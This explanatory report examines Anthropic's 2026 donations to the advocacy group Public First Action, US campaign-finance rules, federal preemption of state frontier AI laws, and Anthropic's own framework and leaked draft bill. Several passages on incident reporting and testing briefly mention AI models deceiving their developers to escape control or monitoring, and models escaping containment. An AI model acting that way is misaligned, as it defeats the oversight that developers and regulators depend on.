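# Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action

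## The donation and the terms needed to follow it

On February 12, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a new advocacy group led by Republican and Democratic strategists. The group wants safety and transparency rules for AI and opposes federal laws that would override state ones. Congressional elections were less than nine months away, and most of the press reported the gift as money for candidates. In April, Anthropic disclosed that it had barred the group from using the money to influence elections. On July 21, Anthropic announced a second $20 million gift with the same restriction, bringing its total to $40 million.

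Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a public purpose alongside its profits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is Anthropic's chief rival. OpenAI's president is a major donor to Leading the Future, the political network that Public First Action's founders set out to counter.

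### What Anthropic announced

In explaining the donation, Anthropic wrote that people already use AI models to automate cyberattacks and might one day use them to make dangerous weapons. It added that powerful systems can take harmful actions that their users neither intended nor control. As an example of how fast models improve, Anthropic said it had redesigned a notoriously hard hiring test for software engineers several times because successive models defeated it. It concluded that decisions made in the next few years would affect nearly every part of public life, and said it did not "want to sit on the sidelines" while others made them. Its four policy aims included transparency rules for the most powerful models and opposition to overriding state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Anthropic also wrote that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other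 side, and that Public First Action was working to fill the gap.

Anthropic's announcement cited "recent polling", without naming the poll, in which 69% of Americans said the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". The number and wording match Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone survey of 1,562 adults conducted from April 3 to 7, 2025. Fifteen percent of them thought the government was doing enough and 16% gave no opinion. The poll was ten months old when Anthropic cited it, but the share was even higher, at 74%, when Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated the question in March 2026. A bigger weakness is that the question was too broad to measure support for the specific policies at issue. Someone worried about job losses or faked videos could easily say that the government does too little about AI without having a view on transparency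 rules for frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) or on whether Washington should override the states.

Anthropic also wrote that there were "no official guardrails in place" and no federal framework on the horizon. The first claim is true only if "official" means "federal", since several states had already passed AI laws. The White House published a framework five weeks later, but Public First Action could not have welcomed it because it would have blocked most state AI laws.

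### How the press reported it

Anthropic did not say in its announcement that the money was for candidates. Yet Rozen (2026), in the Reuters story *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation*, reported that the company "will spend $20 million to back U.S. political candidates", and cited the company's statement as the source. Birnbaum's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, mentioned candidates in the headline but correctly described the recipient as an advocacy group in the text. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) got the recipient wrong, as did Futurism, a technology news site. The most careful of the early accounts was Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, which distinguished the advocacy group from the two super PACs linked to it. But Axios still explained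 the gift's importance by citing the millions that super PACs were raising to sway voters.

In an election year, a reporter could reasonably make the mistake of thinking that Anthropic was paying for campaigns. On the day of the gift, Public First Action announced advertisements supporting Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee, and an allied super PAC announced advertisements for Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator seeking re-election in Nebraska. The group planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties, according to the CNBC report *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations* (Wilkins, 2026). Anthropic itself had written of the need to "mobilize people and politicians".

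How long the impression lasted is harder to excuse. A week later Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described a super PAC as backed by Anthropic, and in March Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) named the Public First super PAC as the recipient of the $20 million. Neither the company nor the group disclosed the restriction until a reporter asked about the legality of the gift. The article that broke the news, *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that the ambiguity had probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors took it for a credible match for Leading the Future. Transformer admitted it had made the same assumption. By July, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), on the second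 gift, instead called the recipient "a lobbying organization" and quoted a spokesperson on the restriction.

### Elections, committees and advertisements

An advocacy nonprofit and a super PAC follow different rules, even when they share founders, donors and most of a name. Many reporters confused the two because of this overlap. The terms below come up throughout the dispute.

Americans usually choose a member of Congress in two rounds. Voters pick each party's candidate in a primary election, and those candidates compete in the general election in November. Jessica Steinmann, for example, won the Republican primary in Texas's 8th district in March 2026, which put her on the November ballot. In a district that leans heavily to one party, the primary effectively decides the seat, and outside money can have more effect in primaries because fewer people vote in them. The midterms are the congressional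 elections held halfway through a president's four-year term. The midterms on November 3, 2026 covered every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects reports on money in federal elections and enforces the rules. These reports are often the only public record of a payment. In mid-April 2026, they showed one $50,000 transfer from Public First Action to one of its allied super PACs, and almost nothing else about who was funding those committees.

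A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to help elect or defeat candidates. An ordinary PAC may give directly to campaigns, within limits. It may take no more than $5,000 a year from any one person, and a well-established PAC may give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election, according to Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*. A company may not use its own money for these contributions, but it may set up a PAC and invite its staff to contribute. Anthropic registered such a PAC, called AnthroPAC, on April 3, 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) described it as a fund for candidates of both parties, paid for by voluntary employee contributions.

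Super PACs grew out of two court decisions in 2010. They may raise and spend unlimited amounts, including money from companies and unions, but they must name their donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future is a super PAC. The legal theory is that spending cannot corrupt a candidate who does not control it. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules, considers the separation between super PACs and candidates largely fictional and blames the FEC for failing to enforce it.

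Super PACs spend mostly on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* defines one as spending on a communication that "expressly advocates" the election or defeat of an identified candidate and is not coordinated with any candidate, campaign or party. In February 2026 the Democratic super PAC allied with Public First Action spent $450,000 on independent expenditures supporting Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who favours AI safety rules.

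Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt nonprofit named for a section of the tax code. The IRS, the federal tax agency, allows these groups to make lobbying their main activity. They may also do some election work if it is not their primary activity, a limit lawyers have often taken to mean less than half of their spending. They may accept gifts of any size and need not publish their donors' names. The public knows of Anthropic's $20 million because Anthropic chose to announce it. A 501(c)(4) may also give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as its donor, so the original donor can remain undisclosed. Campaign Legal Center and other critics call this "dark money".

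An issue advertisement praises or criticises a politician over a policy without telling viewers how to vote. Public First Action ran one saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Many viewers would take that for a campaign advertisement. The legal distinction dates from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Buckley v. Valeo*. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Express Advocacy* recounts that the decision allowed the government to regulate messages with words such as "vote for" or "elect", but not other messages. Groups soon began omitting those words. In 2002 Congress tried to close the gap by regulating broadcast advertisements that named a federal candidate and were aimed at that candidate's voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. The Court narrowed that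 rule in 2007.

In the two campaigns of February 12, Public First Action, the nonprofit, paid for advertisements that focused on Senator Blackburn's work on children's online safety. Defending Our Values, the super PAC, paid for advertisements about Senator Ricketts's support for keeping AI chips away from China. Both campaigns praised a Republican senator's record on technology, and voters saw little sign that the organisations behind them had different limits on what they could fund and different duties to disclose who was paying.

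Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The White House proposed it for AI in its framework of March 20, 2026. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework*, Gottheimer (2026), a Democrat, said the framework "broadly blocks state AI laws" and called it a half-measure.

### Timeline

- August 2025: Leading the Future begins work. By the following February it reports having raised $125 million.
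- November 2025: Chris Stewart and Brad Carson, a Republican and a Democrat who had both served in the House, launch Public First and two super PACs to counter the industry's spending, according to a news digest from the Institute for Family Studies.
- December 2025: President Trump issues an executive order against state AI rules, which Public First Action opposes, as a summary of The Guardian's *Anthropic to donate $20m to US political group backing AI regulation* notes.
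- February 12, 2026: Anthropic announces its first $20 million.
- February 19: news breaks of the $450,000 for Bores. Leading the Future's side has by then spent $1.1 million attacking him.
- Early March: both networks spend in the season's first primaries, in Texas and North Carolina.
- March 20: the White House publishes its AI framework.
- April 3: Anthropic registers AnthroPAC.
- Mid-April: Transformer reports the bar on election use. Three super PACs now work alongside Public First Action, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) records.
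- June: Micah Lasher defeats Bores in the Democratic primary. Up to then, Fortune (2026) reports, this is the only race in the country in which the two sides of the AI dispute have fought each other directly.
- June 30: Public First Action puts its fundraising at more than $80 million, a quarter of it from the previous ten days. Anthropic had not given again by that date, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).
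- July 16: Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reports a personal gift from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to the Public First super PAC.
- July 21: Anthropic announces its second $20 million.
- July: Public First Action starts a $15 million project in support of Republican lawmakers who favour AI guardrails, as the Washington Examiner reports.
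- November 3: Democrats win control of Congress. Super PACs that favour faster AI development struggle to turn their money into victories, by the account of Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

### What a judgement of the gift depends on

This report covers the stakes before the money, because someone who thinks preemption is harmless will see little point in paying to stop it. What would the public have lost if the federal government had overridden state AI laws without replacing them with anything comparable? Were the rules Anthropic asked for in February adequate to the dangers it described, and did it keep asking for them? Who funded the other side, and how fair is it to treat that side as OpenAI's?

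The donation raises legal and accounting questions. Why would a company give to a 501(c)(4) when it could have given to a super PAC or spent the money under its own name? Anthropic had done business with the federal government, and federal contractors may not contribute to federal elections, so what could its donation legally fund? How much of the network's spending can anyone trace to a donor? Does keeping one donor's money out of campaigns matter much if that money covers other expenses and frees other donations for campaigns?

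Other questions concern the results. Which candidates did the network help, and did it choose them for their views on AI or for their chances of winning? Did the spending change the outcome in New York's 12th district, where Bores ran, or anywhere else in November? Anthropic would also have to follow the rules it was paying to promote, so did those rules burden it more or less than they burdened its competitors?

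## Working out what was at stake: federal preemption of state AI laws

When Anthropic made its first gift in February 2026, only state law required American AI companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Congress could have overridden such laws with a single clause, and the House had voted for one in May 2025. How much the public stood to lose depends on what the state laws require and what Congress would have replaced them with.

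### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so a state law cannot be enforced where the two conflict. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by writing a clause into a statute that describes the laws it wants to displace. If a statute has no such clause, a court may still find that it preempts a state law by implication, because nobody could obey both, because the state law would frustrate what Congress set out to do, or because Congress regulated the whole field and left nothing for the states to regulate. An express clause provides more certainty, although courts still have to decide what it covers.

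Congress can set a floor, a minimum that states must respect but may exceed, or a ceiling, which also overrides stricter state laws. Suppose Congress gave AI companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but a ceiling would give companies there the full 15 days. Large technology companies have long wanted a ceiling in privacy law, and Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* compares the AI dispute to that unresolved fight.

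A president alone cannot preempt state law. An executive order instructs federal officials but does not bind the states. Officials can act on it by suing a state or, where Congress allows, by attaching conditions to federal grants. An agency's regulation can override state law only if Congress authorized the agency to make it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. In an article quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Butler wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

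Congress can preempt state AI laws, but the Senate's rules make that hard. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate. Budget bills can avoid this through a procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Outside reconciliation, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators before the midterms, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, and would have had to offer them something in return. Preemption without concessions therefore had a realistic chance only as part of a budget bill or another bill that Congress had to pass.

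### The state laws under threat

Three laws deal directly with frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, and Illinois's SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computational operations. Their heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, which they define by revenue. New York's threshold is $500 million a year, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

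A large developer must publish a framework that explains when it would consider a model's risks catastrophic and how it would respond. The framework also covers how the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and how it decides whether to use models internally. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, which include some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring.

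The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, fines and additional duties. The dates for New York come from The Paypers, and those for Illinois from The Paypers and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
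| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations |
| Additional duties | Whistleblower protections | Filings on ownership and business details | Whistleblower protections, ownership filings and yearly independent audits |

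The fines are small for these companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that barely counts as large under New York's law, though repeated violations could add up. The laws probably do more good by making information public than by imposing fines. Once a company has published a framework, its employees, journalists and state attorneys general can check its conduct against it.

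The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as certain kinds of death, serious injury or major property damage from a single incident, so they have little bearing on biased hiring software, faked videos or chatbots that harm children. States deal with those problems through other laws, which a broad preemption clause would also have threatened.

On the day of Anthropic's first gift, preemption threatened SB 53, the only law then in force; the RAISE Act, which was almost a year from taking effect; and any laws states might pass later. Illinois lawmakers did not pass SB 315 until May.

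### The moratorium and the defence bill

The first and broadest attempt to preempt state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that House Republicans put into their 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. It exempted laws that impose criminal penalties and laws that make AI easier to use. It included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

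Senators from both parties objected to the moratorium. Supporters tried to save it by cutting it to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls this "a clear rejection" of the moratorium but also sees lasting pressure to move authority to Washington. The vote is a poor measure of how many senators oppose preemption in general, because they were voting on a blanket ban with no replacement after a compromise had failed. At its original length, the moratorium would have blocked all three frontier laws until 2035.

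In November 2025, House Republican leaders returned to the idea of preemption and considered adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) dates the first reports to November 17. President Trump publicly supported the leaders the next day. He also declared that month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026).

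A coalition of technology companies, backed by the White House's AI chief, lobbied for the provision, which would have stopped state governments from regulating AI. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said on December 2 that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and that leaders were looking at other places.

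Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* describes preemption as the Republican Party's biggest internal disagreement on technology. Republican states had begun writing their own rules for technology platforms, and many of their representatives in Congress were reluctant to override those rules. Both attempts at preemption had failed before Anthropic gave Public First Action any of the $20 million, so the donation played no part in stopping them.

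### The December 2025 order

Nine days after Scalise spoke, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to a federal broadband programme's funding for purposes other than building networks. The White House also planned to recommend a preemption law to Congress.

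The order had an important exception for data centres, Miller (2025) reported in *US state lawmakers try to tackle rising costs of data center building*. States could keep responding to local complaints about electricity bills. But the planned recommendation to Congress would still cover general permitting reforms for data centres, according to AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*.

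The order cancelled no state law, but it could still raise the cost of passing or defending one. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* also describes direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. Colorado is the most suggestive case. Its 2024 AI Act faced suits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have contributed, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Colorado had already amended the act once.

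On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement based on implied preemption. Under the statement, federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to preempt state laws. A policy statement only sets out how an agency interprets the law, and a court can disagree.

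### The proposals of 2026

The White House's March 20 framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework was not a bill, so it changed nothing by itself. Senator Marsha Blackburn released legislative text for a national framework covering consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property. Her proposal was unlikely to pass either chamber.

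On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first serious bipartisan offer of a compromise on preemption. Two more members from each party joined them, Roll Call (2026) reported. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to accept preemption. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan cited the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, as a reason for supporting the bill.

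The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates the development of an AI model". States could still have applied general laws, such as those on fraud, and regulated how companies offer and use AI after release. In return, frontier developers would have had federal duties much like those in the state laws. Large ones would also have had to hire a licensed independent auditor within a year of enactment, and again every six months.

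The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would leave SB 315 in place. The Future of Privacy Forum, by contrast, expected the clause to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. The forum's reading is more convincing because the main purpose of those laws is to regulate how companies develop frontier models. The forum also warned that many state laws do not separate development from use. For example, a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but a requirement to train the chatbots differently might not.

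Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Haworth said it traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". The first complaint is fair, at least for the three years the clause would last. The second leaves out the audits, which neither California nor New York requires, and the exemption for general laws. But the draft would have given companies more time to report many incidents than New York and Illinois allow, and the federal definition did not cover models that deceive their developers.

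On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as setting uniform standards, with duties that vary by company size. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the three frontier laws, though it could be argued from the word "new" that existing laws would survive. The bill would preserve general laws, protections for minors, rules for businesses that use AI, and states' control over their own purchases.

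### Whether the country needs one rule

Supporters of preemption say that fifty different sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) identifies this as the industry's main argument. It has considerable merit, because a company sells much the same model in every state and cannot easily train one version for California and another for Texas. In practice, the strictest large state may set the rules for people who have no vote there. Severe risks from AI also cross state lines, and the federal government has intelligence and technical expertise that states lack.

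Small firms have a particular reason to want a single national rule, because complying with fifty state laws costs a start-up with ten employees nearly as much as it costs Google, which can spread the expense over far more customers. This argument applies mostly to laws on chatbots, hiring and other everyday uses of AI. The frontier laws do place some duties on any developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, and the Great American AI Act would have exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, but few companies that small can afford to train a model on that scale.

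The three frontier laws are also a weak example of a patchwork, because their definitions and main duties are so similar. A developer could meet all their reporting deadlines by working to the shortest one. Laws on how businesses use AI vary more, so fifty different regimes would be most burdensome there, but the 2026 bills would largely have left those laws alone.

The frontier laws mainly require companies to write and publish documents and to report incidents. That takes staff time, and the Illinois audits will take more, but this seems unlikely to make an American developer lose its lead over Chinese competitors. The argument about China would be stronger against state laws that dictated how companies train their models, or if dozens of states each required a separate audit.

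The case against preemption was simplest when Congress proposed no federal rules to replace the state laws, as with the 2025 moratorium. No federal law required frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and cancelling the state laws would have left a gap of up to ten years in a field that changes every few months. In June 2026 Trump ordered a federal programme for testing advanced models before release, but participation was voluntary.

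Opponents also argue that states can try out rules before Congress adopts them, and events in 2026 support this argument. The Great American AI Act took most of its frontier provisions from the state laws. Its proposal that employers disclose AI-related layoffs resembled a new Connecticut law, and Virginia had ordered a study of licensed AI auditors before the draft appeared. If the moratorium had passed, Congress would have had far fewer working examples to copy.

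Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to learn which state's law prevents them by comparing how many occur in California and Texas. States can still use these experiments to find out more ordinary things, such as whether companies meet the deadlines and whether anyone can learn much from the reports.

State laws also give Congress a reason to act. Companies that want a single national rule have to offer something in return, and LawAI saw this as a chance to get meaningful federal AI policy. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, the industry would have much less reason to negotiate. This is perhaps the best reason for opposing the White House's approach while remaining open to a deal like Obernolte and Trahan's.

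### Where matters stood in December 2026

By early December, Congress had not preempted state AI laws. SB 53 remained in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were weeks from taking effect. Neither the Justice Department's task force nor the Federal Trade Commission's theory had led to a court ruling that settled the question.

The midterms made a blanket moratorium very unlikely. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers. No preemption law can therefore pass without Democratic votes from January 2027 until at least January 2029. The debate has moved to the terms of a federal law. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the FRONTIER Act would survive. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had circulated its own bill, which would override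 some state laws.

Forecasts for 2027 differ widely. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act within months, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. Hashim reasoned that if Democrats ended up with 56 Senate seats, they would need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. For that reason, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an opportunity for light regulation instead.

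In AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, an analyst suggested that Democrats might try to get around a veto by adding AI rules to bills that Congress must pass each year. House Republicans had considered the same tactic for preemption in 2025.

Even a federal floor would leave room for disputes over which state laws are "more protective". If Congress required companies to report every serious incident within 72 hours, California's law would be stricter when lives were in immediate danger and more lenient otherwise.

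## Comparing what Anthropic asked for with what it later proposed

When Anthropic made its first gift in February, it opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". By the autumn it was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden much of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws. Whether the bill contradicted Anthropic's February position depends on what "stronger" meant and how strong the bill's replacement rules were.

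### The four aims of February

Anthropic's first aim was to let the public see how frontier companies manage risks, with rules that applied only to developers of the most powerful models. An earlier proposal by the company, described in PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, would have required much the same documents as the state laws: a published safety framework and, with each model, a report on its testing and safeguards. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details if they justified each redaction. Attorneys general could seek penalties, mainly for false statements, so a company that honestly published a weak plan would have faced little risk of being penalized.

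Such rules would not have changed much at Anthropic. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A legal duty still matters, because a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient.

The second aim combined support for a "robust" federal framework with the condition on preemption. In practice, Congress would have to pass safety rules before overriding state laws or in the same bill, which ruled out the 2025 moratorium. But Anthropic did not say which safeguards Congress had to improve on. A bill could easily be stronger than existing federal law, which had almost no rules for frontier models, and still be weaker than SB 53. The most natural reading is that federal safeguards had to be stronger than the state laws they replaced.

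The third aim was "smart export controls" on AI chips. Under such controls, American companies need a government licence to sell the most advanced chips to certain countries, especially China. The government decides which chips need a licence and how often to refuse one. In July Anthropic extended this aim to cover chipmaking equipment and distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission.

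The fourth aim was targeted regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic did not explain in February what this would involve, but it published a long list of measures in June. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen orders for hazardous sequences and check the identity of customers who request them. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to install security fixes within binding deadlines. Much of the list is public spending rather than regulation, including money for stockpiles of reusable respirators, surveillance that can detect unknown pathogens, and security engineers for water utilities and small hospitals.

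### The move beyond transparency

When Anthropic announced its second gift on July 21, it wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient". Its position had changed by June 10, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted binding rules, with testing and audits like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Under his proposal, the government would block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards.

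In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explained why Anthropic had asked for less before. He wrote that transparency laws, chip controls and data on AI's effects on jobs were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". On this account, Anthropic based its February aims on what it thought it could get from politicians, so the announcement understated what it believed the danger required. The account is plausible, since Congress had come close to banning state AI laws the year before.

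Anthropic (2026) published its detailed proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in June. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

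Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to start using an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the company's most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review and identify any disagreement with the company's main claims. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

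Anthropic was less definite about how to stop a dangerous model and offered lawmakers a range of options. In one, a government agency could act if:

- a company had not published its reports or completed its evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards.

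The agency could fine the company, forbid further releases until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court for these remedies. In an emergency, the agency could still issue a temporary order, which would lapse if a court did not uphold it.

The framework also sets a more precise test for preemption than the February announcement did. Under the framework, Congress should override state law only if the federal rules match or exceed "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it should override state rules only on the subjects the federal rules cover, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and companies should remain liable under other state laws.

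Anthropic's claim in July that the framework was the strongest proposal "from any frontier lab or policymaker to date" is debatable. The framework gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois chose 72 hours. Anthropic suggests "exploring" licences for evaluators, whereas Obernolte and Trahan's draft of the same month would have required licensed auditors. The framework's boldest element, the power to block models, is also the part Anthropic left most undecided.

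### The bill that leaked in October

On October 16, Politico published the draft bill. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an unfinished 37-page document, last edited on September 29. The draft has an empty section for findings, three possible titles and blanks for the size of the penalties. It does not mention Anthropic, so Rijo treated its origin as unconfirmed.

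Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote in a public reply that the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language and that Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices (quoted at length in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

The bill would make the Commerce Department the regulator of frontier AI. Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the department and could take payment from the company they assessed, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

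To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The department would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Under Anthropic's proposal, states could no longer set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting or evaluation. Hashim (2026) concluded in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Cimino wrote that states could still protect whistleblowers, so the whistleblower provisions in the California and Illinois laws would probably survive.

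The table compares the bill with the February condition, interpreted here as a demand for stronger safeguards than those in the state laws the bill would replace.

| Question | State laws | Leaked bill | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it preempt state laws? | Three states regulate frontier developers directly | Bars state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation | Yes |
| Which ones? | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Spares laws on children, privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and whistleblowers | The main duties in all three, and similar laws that states might pass later |
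| Does it cover more models? | Models above 10^26 operations | Models above 10^25 operations | Yes |
| Is outside evaluation stronger? | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028, none in California or New York | Every 180 days, by evaluators who certify themselves | More frequent, but possibly less rigorous |
| Is incident reporting faster? | 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within days | Unclear |
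| Are the fines higher? | Maximums of $1 million to $3 million | Amounts in brackets or blank | Unknown |
| Can a regulator stop a dangerous model? | The three laws rely mainly on disclosure and fines | Commerce can ask a court for a suspension; states cannot order one on grounds of catastrophic risk | A new federal power, but hard to use |
| Can the rules become stricter without Congress? | Yes, because states can pass new laws | No | Weaker |

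The fine amounts left blank in Anthropic's bill matter a good deal. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. Similar daily fines would make Anthropic's bill far tougher on this point than any of the state laws, but with a low cap it might be no tougher at all.

The bill had advantages over the state laws of October 2026. The only one in force, SB 53, required no outside evaluation. Hashim, who was highly critical of the bill, thought its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research improved on those in the FRONTIER Act. Someone at Anthropic could therefore argue in good faith that the bill met the February condition.

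It looks worse beside the laws that states were likely to pass next. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes the disputed Massachusetts Senate proposal, which would require independent evaluations every four months, compared with about every six months in the leaked bill. Preemption would stop Massachusetts from enforcing such a rule.

The bill also fell short of the test Anthropic had set in June, because it did not match the strongest measures in the framework. In the framework, Anthropic had warned against "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose whichever evaluator demands least, and had suggested official ratings and random assignment to prevent it. The bill let evaluators certify themselves. The framework had also allowed temporary orders before a court ruled, but the bill required Commerce to persuade a judge first.

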